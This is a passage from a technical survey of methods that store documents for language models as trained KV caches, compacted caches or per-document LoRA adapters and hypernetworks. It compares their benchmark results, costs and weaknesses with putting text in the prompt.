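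On long-document tests, cartridges trained this way performed as well on average as the model with the text in its prompt, while using 38.6 times less memory. The smaller caches let a server produce up to 26.4 times as many tokens per second. A cartridge can also cover a document that is too long for the prompt. One test used a 484,000-token textbook on Kalamang, a language with little written material. The cartridge's translations scored 11 points higher on a measure of character overlap than those of the model with the book's first 130,000 tokens in its prompt, but only matched those of the model with a curated selection from the book. Eyuboglu and colleagues also found that cartridges did better than LoRA adapters.

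### Making cartridges work together

A library of documents needs many cartridges, and a question may require several at once. Eyuboglu and colleagues reported that separately trained cartridges could be placed end to end and queried together. Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (*Cartridges at Scale*, 2026) found that this fails badly with larger numbers of cartridges. They trained one cartridge for each of 20 fictional patient records and asked Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with five options.

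| How the cartridges were trained | Only the right one loaded | All 20 loaded |
|---|---|---|
| Each one alone | 73.6% | 26.0% |
| With others, from a pool of 10 | 78.9% | 56.4% |
| With others, from a pool of 20 | 79.0% | 77.8% |

The model scored 37.5% without any record, so loading all 20 separately trained cartridges was worse than loading none. The mass formula suggests this is because a cartridge trained alone competes only with the tokens of questions about its own patient, so it isn't trained to keep its mass low on questions about other patients.

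Hardalov and colleagues remedy this by including distractors in training. In three-quarters of the examples, the student has only the right cartridge. In the rest, it also has a random selection of others. The teacher's probabilities stay the same, so the loss penalises any cartridge that disturbs answers about another document.

They also tested whether the answers depend on having the right cartridge loaded. With a random subset of cartridges loaded, accuracy was 78% to 87% on questions about patients in the subset and 27% to 31% on questions about other patients. Shuffling the order of the cartridges made no difference.

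A GPU can't hold hundreds of cartridges during training, since one with 1,000 entries takes about 550 megabytes. The program therefore keeps a small pool on the GPU and regularly swaps some for others in storage, giving priority to those with the least training. A larger model writes the questions 20 at a time, which is up to 20 times more efficient than writing them one by one. Long documents get more questions, because they usually contain more facts.

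How much a document can be compressed depends on what people ask about it. On the patient records, accuracy was 81.1% with a cartridge half as long as the text and 77.3% with one a hundredth as long. On company reports, where questions require exact figures from tables, the same reduction in length lowered accuracy from 62.7% to 23.0%. With the full text in the prompt, accuracy was 87.4% on the patient records and 66.8% on the company reports.

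### Compaction: fitting a smaller cache

Compaction, the method in *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* (2026), starts from the KV cache that the model computes when it reads a document. It looks for a smaller set of keys and values with the same effect on attention. By the mass formula, a block of keys and values affects a query only through its output $o_B$ and its mass $Z_B$. The smaller block $B'$ should therefore satisfy, for each query $q$ that the model is likely to use,

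$$o_{B'}(q)\approx o_B(q),\qquad Z_{B'}(q)\approx Z_B(q)$$

A replacement for a block must match its mass as well as its output. Suppose a block has 100 entries with the same value, all with a score of 0. One entry with that value and score has the same output, but its mass is 1 instead of 100. The Ireland prompt has a mass of 32.2, so the block's share of the weight would drop from 76% to 3%. Raising the single entry's score to 4.6 brings its mass back to about 100 and its share back to 76%.

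Compaction is fitted to reproduce the attention inside each layer, while a cartridge is trained to match the model's final predictions. Compaction also needs no synthetic conversations. *Where Should a Document Live* (Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on Qwen3-8B, using cartridges trained with distractors.

| Test | Compaction | Cartridges |
|---|---|---|
| Patient records, half length | 87.7% | 81.1% |
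| Patient records, a hundredth | 46.5% | 77.3% |
| Company reports, half length | 66.4% | 62.7% |
| Company reports, a twentieth | 19.3% | 45.0% |
| Patient records, one passage retrieved | 72.9% | 70.8% |
| Patient records, ten passages retrieved | 56.3% | 83.2% |

In the last two rows, a search program chooses which documents' caches to load. At half the original length, Compaction performs almost as well as the full text and avoids the compute-heavy training. At higher compression, training on the final predictions gives better results. Compaction also gets worse as more documents are joined, much as cartridges do when trained alone. It matches attention for each document separately, without distractors present.

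With a cartridge loaded, the model's scores on general tests of mathematics, coding, instruction following and knowledge fell by 6% overall, and by 13% on coding. Compaction avoids this drop. Unloading the cartridge restores the model, as with an adapter.

Stored keys and values also work only with the model they were made for. *MEMORILLA* (Fallahpour, Idehpour and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by storing one ordinary text embedding per passage. A separate trained module uses attention, guided by the question, to read all the embeddings, then gives the frozen model 16 vectors as extra input tokens. On FactKG, a test of claims about a knowledge graph, the method scored 84.3%, compared with 80.4% for putting the full text in the prompt. But the module had been trained on examples from all eight of the study's tests, and the model given the full text had not. The method did worse than text retrieval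 on questions beginning with "who" or "which", where the answer is often an exact name.

### TokenMem and facts that contradict the model

A bank is most useful when it can correct what the model has already learned. Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *TokenMem* that sharing one softmax between the prompt and the supplied passage makes this difficult. If the prompt's tokens match each other strongly, little attention weight is left for the passage. TokenMem therefore reads the passage through a separate attention step with its own softmax.

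For each question, a search program selects one passage, and the frozen model reads it in a separate run. TokenMem stores the passage's hidden states $m$ from every layer. When the model answers the question, each layer finishes its normal work and then adds a second attention output:

$$h_{\text{out}}=h+W_\beta\,\text{Attn}(h,m),\qquad W_\beta=\alpha AB$$

The second attention step reuses the model's query, key and value matrices. The weights on the passage always sum to 1, however strongly the prompt's tokens match each other, so only the gate $W_\beta$ can limit the effect of an irrelevant passage. The gate is a product of two thin matrices, as in LoRA, and starts at zero. Only the gate is trained, and it has 3 to 7 million parameters in total.

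Yu and colleagues tested TokenMem with passages that support a wrong answer. One states that a petrol engine converts potential energy into nuclear energy. The table's first four numeric columns show how often the model gave the passage's wrong answer on school science and medical questions. The last two show accuracy on news questions when the passages were correct.

| Model | Science, text in prompt | Science, TokenMem | Medicine, text in prompt | Medicine, TokenMem | News, text in prompt | News, TokenMem |
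|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.0% | 69.0% | 52.3% | 70.2% | 95.4% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.4% | 40.2% | 47.4% | 61.5% | 96.3% | 90.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19.1% | 83.5% | 47.6% | 84.6% | 96.6% | 88.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.6% | 41.2% | 45.4% | 27.6% | 91.7% | 69.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 32.9% | 47.5% | 60.7% | 61.8% | 95.1% | 80.0% |

The abstract's figure of 69% to 70% is for Qwen3-4B only. TokenMem followed false passages more often than the text version in nine of ten comparisons, but when the passage was correct, it was less accurate than the text version in all five models.

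The separate softmax alone does not explain these gains, which also depend on the second of two training phases. In the first phase, the gate learns from 50,000 news questions whose answers are in the passage. The second adds false passages, with the passage's answer as the target. After the first phase alone, Qwen3-8B followed only 2.4% of the false science passages and 20.0% of the medical ones, far fewer than the text version, which had no training. The second phase raised the figures to 40.2% and 61.5%.

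The text version was also at a disadvantage because Yu and colleagues compressed its passages to 64 tokens, while TokenMem could read up to 256. The false passages were 150 to 200 words long, so the compression removed most of their text, possibly including the relevant claim. A fairer baseline would receive the whole passage and train on the same false examples, for instance with a LoRA. Yu and colleagues reject this option because it would modify the base model's weights, but a LoRA kept separate from those weights can be removed as easily as TokenMem's gate.

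They also report that the gate's contribution in Qwen3-8B was larger for false passages than for true ones in 31 of 36 layers, and conclude that the gate had learned to detect conflicts. The measurement used the 100 pairs of passages with the largest difference, so it doesn't show how the gate behaves on typical questions.

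## Adapters made from single documents

A cartridge stores a document as keys and values for attention. Other methods turn a document into a small change to the model's weights, usually a LoRA adapter. For each question, a search program picks the relevant documents and the system merges their adapters into the frozen model, which then answers without the text in its prompt. After the merge, the model runs at its ordinary speed, however long the documents were.

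### Parametric RAG

Su, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation*, prepare an adapter for each Wikipedia passage in advance. The method has four steps.

1. The model rewrites the passage in different words and generates three question-answer pairs about it.
2. The researchers join the rewritten passage, a question and its answer into one text. They train a LoRA of rank 2 on the feed-forward layers to predict every token of that text.
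3. When a user asks a question, a keyword search picks three passages.
4. The system adds up their adapters and the model answers from the question alone.

Leaving out either the rewriting or the questions lowers the scores. Leaving out the questions lowers them more, and leaving out both lowers them the most.

The table gives F1 scores for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. PopQA questions are about single facts, while the other tests include questions that combine several.

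| How the model receives the passages | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | PopQA | ComplexWebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | 33.7 | 22.8 | 16.1 | 35.5 |
| Rewrites and questions in the prompt | 24.0 | 20.0 | 22.6 | 34.8 |
| Adapters | 39.3 | 35.6 | 24.1 | 45.4 |
| Text in the prompt and adapters | 42.6 | 45.6 | 30.6 | 47.3 |

Adapters beat text in the prompt on all four tests with this model. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama they did worse on HotpotQA and ComplexWebQuestions.

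It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from facts in the passages, because training each adapter also teaches the model to answer questions briefly, and F1 penalises correct but wordy answers. In another experiment, Su and colleagues started each adapter from weights trained on 600 question-answer pairs from the benchmarks' training sets. This raised the ComplexWebQuestions score from 45.4 to 55.9, although none of the pairs were test questions. The comparison lacks a run with no documents and a run with adapters for random passages, which would show how much the training on answer format contributes.

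*Decoupling Knowledge and Task Subspaces for Composable Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes a way to separate task behaviour from document knowledge. The method first trains a shared "task" LoRA that learns the answer format and style of reasoning, then freezes it and trains a "knowledge" LoRA for each document on top. When the system merges the adapters for several documents, it applies the task LoRA only once. In the original method, each document's adapter includes its own copy of the task behaviour, so merging three documents' adapters applies it three times.

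### What each document costs

Su and colleagues put an adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama at 2.36 million parameters and 4.7 megabytes. Adapters for a million documents would take 4.7 terabytes, while a page of plain text takes a few kilobytes. Preparing an adapter takes about as much computation as processing 12 times the document's tokens. If each question needs six documents, each about as long as the question, leaving them out of the prompt saves roughly six documents' worth of tokens per question. The adapters then save more computation than their preparation takes once there are more than two questions for every document in the collection.

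Most collections are unlikely to reach that rate evenly across their documents. Su and colleagues cite a survey in which 96.55% of web pages received no visits from Google, and they suggest making adapters only for popular documents. The time saved per question is also smaller than they state. On 2WikiMultihopQA, answering took 2.34 seconds with adapters and 3.03 seconds with text, but loading and merging the adapters took another 0.32 seconds, which reduces the saving to 12%.

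Caccia and colleagues (2025) also train LoRA adapters for single documents, which they call "knowledge modules", but with a different objective. Like a cartridge, a knowledge module learns to make the model behave as if the document were in its prompt. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) measured the time and memory needed for similar training with a Gemma 2 model of about 2 billion parameters. Training a rank-8 adapter on 25 generated questions about a long document took about seven to eight minutes and 46 to 60 gigabytes of additional GPU memory. The adapter has about 2.4 million parameters, or 4.8 megabytes at two bytes each. Training on 100 questions about a short passage took over ten minutes, and the model still scored only 65% as high as it did with the passage in its prompt.

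### Doc-to-LoRA

A hypernetwork avoids the separate training run for each document. *Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation using Latent Routing of LoRA Adapters* (2025) describes an early system, DyPRAG, which starts from a set of documents with trained adapters and trains a hypernetwork to reproduce each adapter from the hidden state at the document's last token. DyPRAG does not have to store an adapter for every document, but the hypernetwork gets all its information about a document from a single vector.

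Doc-to-LoRA gives its hypernetwork the hidden states of every token at every layer. For each layer of Gemma, eight learned queries attend to the document's hidden states and produce eight vectors. An output network turns each vector into one row of $A$ and one column of $B$, which gives a rank-8 LoRA for the second matrix of the feed-forward layer. The hypernetwork has 309 million trainable parameters and produces the whole adapter in about 0.2 seconds.

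It splits a long document into chunks and makes an adapter for each. Joining the matrices end to end gives an adapter of higher rank, which has the same effect as adding the separate corrections:

$$\begin{bmatrix}B^{(1)}&B^{(2)}\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}A^{(1)}\\A^{(2)}\end{bmatrix}=B^{(1)}A^{(1)}+B^{(2)}A^{(2)}$$

Parametric RAG merges adapters with the same kind of sum, but it trains each one separately. In the later part of its training, Doc-to-LoRA splits half of the passages into two to eight pieces each, so that the hypernetwork can learn to make adapters that work well when combined.

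Charakorn and colleagues collected about 3.2 million passages, mostly from educational web pages, and had a larger model generate questions about them. They then trained the hypernetwork across all the passages with the same objective used to train a cartridge. Training took about five days on eight GPUs. Each target model needs its own hypernetwork.

The table gives the model's score as a share of what it scores when the text is in the prompt. The other column shows results for adapters trained on 20 generated questions per short passage or 25 per long document.

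| Test | Doc-to-LoRA | Separately trained adapter |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, short passages | 81.4% | 68.9% |
| ROPES, short passages | 90.6% | 77.6% |
| DROP, short passages | 65.5% | 50.4% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, long documents | 85.7% | 74.5% |
| QASPER, long documents | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| MultiFieldQA, long documents | 48.1% | 52.8% |

These shares include what the model can answer without the document. On SQuAD, Gemma recovers 18.5% of the words in the correct answers without the passage and 88.6% with it, so an adapter that added nothing would still have a share of about 20%.

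The hypernetwork was less successful with long documents on two of the three tests. Its longest training passage had 2,344 tokens, while the test documents had up to 32,000. But 2WikiMultihopQA also has long documents, so length alone does not explain the low scores. Its text comes from Wikipedia, some of which Gemma may already have learned, whereas QASPER asks about scientific papers. With Mistral-7B as the target model, none of the methods that store long documents in weights did much better than giving the model no document. Charakorn and colleagues offer no explanation.

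Doc-to-LoRA can preserve an exact number under favourable conditions. In a separate experiment, a simplified version was trained on passages of up to 256 tokens to store one four-digit "magic number" hidden in irrelevant text. It then recalled such numbers almost perfectly from texts of up to 40,000 tokens, five times Gemma's context limit, but the hypernetwork had been trained on exactly this question. Of the three short-passage tests, Doc-to-LoRA scored lowest on DROP, which often requires counting or arithmetic with figures from a passage.

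An adapter can also disrupt answers to unrelated questions. Charakorn and colleagues made one from the sentence "You are a useful assistant." and then asked the adapted model SQuAD questions without their passages. It scored 0.096, compared with 0.201 for the original model with that sentence in its prompt. Every question in training had been about the adapter's document, so the hypernetwork was never trained to leave other answers unchanged. They suggest adding unrelated questions to the training data, and a similar remedy worked for cartridges.

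### SHINE

*SHINE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the target model, Qwen3-8B, as part of the hypernetwork. It appends 148 learned "memory tokens" to a document and runs the result through the model, with a trained LoRA attached to help it read the document. The memory tokens' hidden states at all 36 layers contain $36\times148\times4{,}096\approx 21.8$ million numbers, exactly the number of parameters in a rank-8 LoRA that covers every matrix in the model.

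A small four-layer transformer then processes these numbers, alternating between attention across the model's layers and attention across the memory tokens. The program splits the output and reshapes it into the matrices $A$ and $B$. Because information passes between layers in both directions, the adapter for a low layer can depend on what the higher layers computed about the document. In Doc-to-LoRA, by contrast, each layer's adapter depends only on the hidden states entering that layer.

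Liu and colleagues first trained SHINE on 6 billion tokens of text. Half of the time, the model had to reproduce a document from its adapter. The rest of the time, the hypernetwork received the document without its last 10% to 30%, and the model had to reproduce the whole document. They then trained SHINE further on questions. SHINE makes an adapter in 0.3 seconds, while training one takes 29 seconds.

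| Test (F1) | No text | Text in the prompt | SHINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 27.8 | 48.7 | 60.2 |
| HotpotQA | 26.9 | 68.7 | 59.0 |
| SQuAD, original passages | 22.0 | 86.8 | 63.6 |
| SQuAD, about 500 tokens | 22.0 | 85.9 | 53.4 |
| SQuAD, about 1,000 tokens | 22.0 | 85.1 | 44.5 |
| SQuAD, about 2,000 tokens | 22.0 | 84.9 | 37.5 |

SHINE scored higher on 2WikiMultihopQA than the model given the text, but SHINE had been trained on questions from all the datasets in the table and could learn their style of answer. The model given the text had no such training, so SHINE's higher score is not evidence that an adapter conveys more than the document does.

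The SQuAD rows show the effect of length more clearly, because the questions stay the same and only irrelevant passages are added. With the original passages, SHINE achieves 64% of the improvement over no text that comes from putting the text in the prompt. At 2,000 tokens, beyond its training limit of 1,150, this falls to 25%. The adapter has about 19,000 parameters for every token of a 1,150-token document, so it is unlikely to lack capacity. The hypernetwork probably fails to encode the right details.

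A recurrent version reads long documents in chunks and uses the adapter from each chunk to adjust how it reads the next. After training on texts of up to 18,000 tokens, it scored 20.1 on QASPER, compared with 14.0 when no text was provided and 42.4 when the text was in the prompt.

*Internalizer* (2026) applies the idea to a much larger model, the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Flash. The model predicts each token of an unseen document, up to 4,096 tokens long, from all the preceding ones. It gets about 63% of the tokens right without an adapter and 84.9% with an adapter made from the document. The test does not require the model to answer questions, and the 15% of tokens it still gets wrong could include many of the names and figures that a reader would want.

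### Scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (July 2026), Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov measured how such hypernetworks improve with size. They made questions from Wikidata triples, and some of these questions require chaining up to four facts. The hypernetwork receives a few triples written as sentences, one of which is relevant to the question, and produces a rank-4 LoRA for a frozen Qwen2.5 model.

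They varied one quantity at a time and fitted a power law, $\mathcal{L}=ax^b$, to the final loss. The percentages in the table follow from the fitted exponents, since doubling $x$ multiplies the loss by $2^b$. The last column is for reworded questions from philosophy, linguistics and civil engineering, three fields left out of training.

| Quantity varied | Range | Fitted loss | Change per doubling | Change on reworded questions |
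|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernetwork width | 64–1,024 | $1.02\,x^{-0.096}$ | −6.4% | −2.5% |
| Hypernetwork layers | 1–16 | $0.677\,x^{-0.088}$ | −5.9% | −2.9% |
| Target model's parameters | 0.5–14 billion | $72\,x^{-0.226}$ | −14.5% | −7.1% |
| Facts in each input | 2–52 | $0.667\,x^{-0.080}$ | −5.4% | −1.9% |

A larger target model lowers the loss most. Halving the loss through width alone would require a hypernetwork about 1,400 times as wide, far outside the range tested. The largest hypernetworks already had more parameters than the 1.5-billion-parameter model they adapted. The smallest target model did worse than its curve predicts, which may mean that a model needs a minimum size to use generated adapters.

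Only one fact in each input is relevant, so larger inputs contain more distractors. The last row therefore shows that training with more distractors lowers the loss, not how many facts an adapter can hold.

It is also not entirely clear what the experiments measure. Dhankhar and colleagues state that the model has no access to the facts at test time, but elsewhere they describe adapters that depend on facts supplied at test time. The test triples did not occur in training, so if the hypernetwork doesn't receive them during the test either, a lower loss must come from better handling of the questions and from knowledge already in Qwen. Larger models contain more of this knowledge, which would help explain the steep effect of target size.

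As the target model grew, ordinary LoRA training improved slightly faster than the hypernetwork on questions like those in training, with an exponent of −0.250 against −0.226. The hypernetwork improved faster on reworded questions from new fields, with −0.107 against −0.083. These exponents are rates of improvement, so they do not show which method has the lower loss at a given size.

### MLP Memory

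Another approach trains one extra network on a whole collection, so that it can replace both the documents and the search program. MLP Memory, introduced by Wei and colleagues in 2026, is trained to imitate a retriever that works on single tokens. For each position in a text, this retriever finds up to 1,024 similar positions in the collection and turns the tokens that followed them into a probability distribution. If most of the similar passages continue with "Dublin", "Dublin" gets a high probability.

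The added network learns to predict this distribution directly from the language model's hidden state, so no search is necessary when the model runs. The system then mixes the two sets of probabilities:

$$P(w)=\lambda\,P_{\text{memory}}(w)+(1-\lambda)\,P_{\text{model}}(w)$$

If the memory gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.8, the model gives it 0.2 and the memory's weight is $\lambda=0.55$, the combined probability is 0.53. The memory changes only the model's final prediction, so the model's layers can't combine information from the memory with information in the prompt.

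### Deep Fusion Memory

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Fusion Memory*, bring the memory into the hidden states instead. They divide Wikipedia text into chunks of 32 tokens. For each chunk, a retriever uses the preceding chunk to find 16 similar passages, and a frozen encoder turns each passage into a vector. A separate transformer learns to predict the 16 vectors from the text so far.

Four layers of the frozen language model read the predicted vectors through an added attention step with its own softmax, much as in TokenMem. If $o_{t,a}$ is the output of attention head $a$ for token $t$, the hidden state becomes

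$$\tilde h_t=h_t+\text{SelfAttn}(h)_t+W_O\,[g_{t,1}o_{t,1};\dots;g_{t,H}o_{t,H}]$$

where each gate $g_{t,a}$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the token's hidden state. Training minimises the sum of the ordinary next-word loss and the squared error of the predicted vectors.

Because Deep Fusion Memory searches once per chunk, it needs only 125 million searches to prepare training data from a collection of 4 billion tokens, compared with 4 billion for MLP Memory. It also adds half as many parameters, 0.75 billion, and took 24 hours to train on 16 GPUs, compared with 64 hours for MLP Memory.

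The table gives scores on Natural Questions and the average over six question-answering tests, none of which supplies a source document.

| Method | Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | Mistral-7B, average | Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions | Qwen3-8B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.3 | 13.6 | 17.6 | 22.7 |
| One retrieved passage in the prompt | 24.0 | 23.4 | 24.4 | 20.9 |
| LoRA of equal size | 14.2 | 15.5 | 11.7 | 14.7 |
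| MLP Memory | 26.3 | 22.1 | 18.3 | 23.8 |
| Deep Fusion Memory | 33.6 | 27.2 | 27.5 | 26.5 |

Deep Fusion Memory's lead over MLP Memory is probably real, because Wei and colleagues gave MLP Memory an advantage by choosing its best $\lambda$ for each task on the test questions. For Qwen3-8B on one of the tests, the best value was zero, which switches the memory off. The lead over retrieval is less convincing, because the retrieval baseline used only one passage and, with Qwen3-8B, scored below the original model on average.

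The position of the memory affects the results. Reading it only in Mistral's last layer lowered the average from 27.2 to 21.1, and reading it only in the last four layers gave 22.1. This fits the research on recall. The number of predicted vectors made little difference, since 2 vectors still gave an average of 26.9.

It is unclear how much imitating a retriever contributes, because the added modules also learn from the ordinary next-word loss on billions of tokens of Wikipedia and could store facts without retrieved targets. Wei and colleagues tested different sizes, layers and gates, but did not train a version without the targets or with random targets.

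Training on legal text raised Qwen3-8B's average score over 20 Chinese legal tasks from 38.5 to 46.6 with Deep Fusion Memory and to 45.7 with LoRA. But on reciting a specified article of law, Deep Fusion Memory scored 29.7 and LoRA 54.2. The vectors that Deep Fusion Memory learns to predict summarise whole passages, so they may not preserve exact wording. On multiple-choice questions about legal knowledge, the score fell from 70.6 to 53.8 with Deep Fusion Memory and to 30.0 with LoRA, even though both methods left the original weights frozen.

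## How the methods compare with each other and with text in the prompt

Most of the results so far come from developers who tested their own methods against baselines they chose. In September 2026, Rakotonirina and colleagues published a broader comparison, which is also the source of the earlier figures on Compaction and cartridges. They tested Compaction, cartridges, LoRA, bottleneck adapters and full fine-tuning on Qwen3-8B, using the same documents and questions.

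### Five methods with the right document

The documents are fictional patient records, stories and articles, scientific papers, company reports and IBM support notes. Compaction needs no training. For the other four methods, a larger model wrote questions about the documents, and Qwen3-8B answered them with the text in its prompt. This produced 40,000 training examples per test set. Each method was then trained to match Qwen3-8B's probabilities for those answers without the text in the prompt, as a cartridge is. LoRA's average fell from 64.6 to 60.9 when it was instead trained on the answers as ordinary text.

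The table gives scores when the system always loads the right document.

| Method | Patient records | Company reports | Support notes | Average of all five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 37.5 | 2.9 | 21.1 | 24.9 |
| Text in the prompt | 87.4 | 66.8 | 74.7 | 73.6 |
| Compaction | 87.7 | 66.4 | 76.0 | 73.4 |
| Cartridges | 81.1 | 62.7 | 75.8 | 70.6 |
| LoRA | 75.3 | 49.0 | 74.3 | 64.5 |
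| Bottleneck adapters | 74.8 | 44.1 | 72.5 | 62.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 69.0 | 41.6 | 76.0 | 59.8 |

On the support notes, every method scores within about two points of text in the prompt. A judge model marks these answers and accepts any wording with the right meaning. On the company reports, the model must take exact figures from tables and put them into a formula, and LoRA scores 18 points lower than text in the prompt. Full fine-tuning does worst on tests that penalise badly formed answers, which suggests it damages more than factual recall.

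The methods used different amounts of storage to get these scores. The two cache methods store half as many entries as the document has tokens, so their size grows with the document's length, while a LoRA of rank 64 always has about 113 million parameters, or 226 megabytes. A cartridge for an average company report takes about 76 megabytes, so LoRA uses three times the storage on company reports and still does worse. On patient records, which are more than ten times as long, the cartridge is almost four times as large as the LoRA.

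When Rakotonirina and colleagues compared the methods at equal sizes, cartridges beat LoRA and bottleneck adapters on all five datasets. Larger adapters did better only up to a point. Compression lowered the cartridges' scores as little on the stories and articles as on the patient records, from 78.6 at half the original length to 76.4 at a hundredth. Compaction scored about ten points lower than the adapters once it shortened the text more than 50-fold.

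### Several documents at once

In practice, a search program has to find the document, and it usually returns several candidates. The researchers joined the caches of these documents end to end and averaged the weights of the adapters. With three LoRAs, averaging gives

$$W_0+\tfrac13\,(B_1A_1+B_2A_2+B_3A_3)$$

With three retrieved passages, the right document's correction keeps only a third of its strength and is mixed with parts of two irrelevant corrections. LoRA's score on the support notes fell from 57.4 with one retrieved passage to 23.5 with three, and its score on the company reports fell from 34.5 to 4.9. Both three-passage scores are within about two points of the scores with no document.

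A higher rank did not help, and neither did a better merging rule. With five retrieved passages, TIES and two other rules scored within about a point of plain averaging. Back and colleagues had found TIES clearly better than adding the corrections, but it does not help much when adapters are this hard to combine. One LoRA trained on all the documents together did better, scoring 40.0 on the support notes and 13.0 on the company reports. On the support notes with ten retrieved passages, Compaction scored 26.4 and cartridges scored 70.9.

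However, the cartridges had an advantage because they were trained with other documents' cartridges loaded as distractors, while each LoRA was trained alone. Hardalov and colleagues found that cartridges trained alone also fail when loaded with others. Three of the four researchers who ran the comparison had developed distractor training. Nobody in the study tried it on LoRA, so the collapse may come from training adapters separately and not from storing facts in weight matrices.

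### Cost per question and damage to other abilities

Text in the prompt requires the most computation per question, since the model has to process about 1,000 tokens for a company report and 11,000 for a patient record. With an adapter, the model processes only the question. Rakotonirina and colleagues compared processing text with loading cartridges for ten documents totaling 120,000 tokens. Processing the text took 400 to 800 milliseconds, while loading ten cartridges a twentieth as long as the text took 30 to 50. One can also save the text's ordinary KV cache, but that needs 20 times as much memory as the cartridges, about 17 gigabytes in this example.

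Whether adapters are faster than text in the prompt depends on how often the system changes them. Back and colleagues timed 30 questions in a row about one long document, with its adapters already in GPU memory, and the whole run took less time than with the text in the prompt. Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that when each question needs different adapters for short passages, loading and managing the adapters takes longer than reading the text.

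Rakotonirina and colleagues also ran the general tests on LoRA, bottleneck adapters and full fine-tuning. Cartridges had lost 6% overall on these tests and Compaction nothing, though the cartridges' loss on programming reached 16 points at high compression. LoRA left the scores unchanged at every size. Small bottleneck adapters did too, but the largest cut the school mathematics score from about 92 to 60. Full fine-tuning did severe damage. The researchers attribute LoRA's good result to its thin matrices, because bottleneck adapters of the same size did more harm.

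The result for LoRA seems to contradict that of Pletenev and colleagues, whose model lost 15% of its reliable answers after a LoRA had learned ten facts, but the two studies trained and tested differently. Pletenev and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher, trained on bare answers, and asked about thousands of individual facts, few of which a general exam covers. A LoRA can evidently displace some of a model's facts while leaving its skills intact.

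The ranking also depends on the model. On Gemma-3-12B, text in the prompt averaged 68.9 and Compaction 65.2, but LoRA scored 50.8 and cartridges 37.3. The cartridges cut Gemma's score on school mathematics from 88.7 to 36.1, and Rakotonirina and colleagues attribute the cartridges' poor recall to this damage. They tested no larger models, and all the trained methods depended on the same synthetic questions. The comparison leaves out hypernetworks, banks of encoded triples, memory layers and added feed-forward slots, so no common test covers those methods.

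### Old knowledge in tests of new knowledge

Text in the prompt had also done better in earlier comparisons. For *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) wrote 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the training data of their three models ended. They compared retrieving Wikipedia passages for each question with training the whole model on the articles.

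| Model | Unchanged | Retrieved text | Trained on the articles | Trained on ten paraphrases | Paraphrases and retrieved text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 87.5% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 58.5% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 52.0% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 87.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 82.6% |

Training on the original articles helped little and made Llama 2 worse. Accuracy rose with every added paraphrase but stayed far below that of retrieval. The test favours retrieval somewhat, because GPT-4 wrote each question from one of the passages in the search index. Ovadia and colleagues also trained only on running text. Later methods, which train on questions and answers, store facts much better, so the size of the gap is mainly of historical interest.

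In the first column, the unchanged Mistral scored 48% on events it could not have learned about, while guessing would score 25%. A model can often rule out unlikely options from what it already knows. Unless a study reports the score without added knowledge, readers cannot tell how much of the result comes from that knowledge.

This problem is worse in tests on Wikipedia, since nearly every language model has trained on it. An adapter made from a Wikipedia passage may only help the model recall a fact it had already learned. Tang and colleagues checked this for Parametric RAG by writing 600 questions about news articles from 2025, all later than the models' training data. They also replaced the F1 score, which penalises extra words, with a judge model that checks whether the answer is right. In one case, "her nose, as she fractured it and lost some teeth" had an F1 of 0.33, while "her nose"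 had 1.0.

The table shows the percentage of right answers from Qwen2.5-7B. The first column averages results over four test sets with Wikipedia passages.

| What the model receives | Wikipedia, passages from a search | HotpotQA, right passages | 2025 news, right passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 27.9 | 20.3 | 15.8 |
| Text | 31.3 | 67.3 | 69.8 |
| Adapters | 33.3 | 32.3 | 20.3 |
| Text and adapters | 34.4 | 80.7 | 77.2 |

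In the first column, the adapters do better than text in the prompt. On the news, they add only 4.5 points, while text adds 54. Not all of this reversal is due to what the model already knew, because the news test also supplied the right passages, while the Wikipedia tests relied on a keyword search. Wrong passages in the prompt can mislead the model, and on one Wikipedia test they lowered its score from 33.7 to 26.0. HotpotQA helps to separate the two effects because it is also about Wikipedia but supplies the right passages. Text does far better than the adapters there too, so much of the adapters' success in the first column reflects poor search results. But the adapters still add 12 points on HotpotQA, more than on the news, as one would expect if they partly revive what the model has already learned.

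Tang and colleagues also tested DyPRAG, the early hypernetwork that makes an adapter from a single vector. With the two smaller models they tried, it did no better on the news than giving the model only the question. Its adapters for unrelated articles were almost as similar to each other as those for passages from the same article, so it seems to produce nearly the same adapter for every document.

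### Text and adapters together

The combination of text and adapters scored highest in all three columns. One reason may be that each adapter's training texts put the passage before the question, so including the passage in the prompt gives the model almost exactly the input the adapter was trained on. Tang and colleagues tested part of this explanation by combining the text with a general adapter, trained on 400 examples sampled from the same pool of texts as the passages' own adapters. The general adapter raised the HotpotQA score from 67.3 to 73.0, while the passages' own adapters raised it to 80.3. So the adapters contribute something specific to the passage, even if it isn't enough to answer questions without the text.

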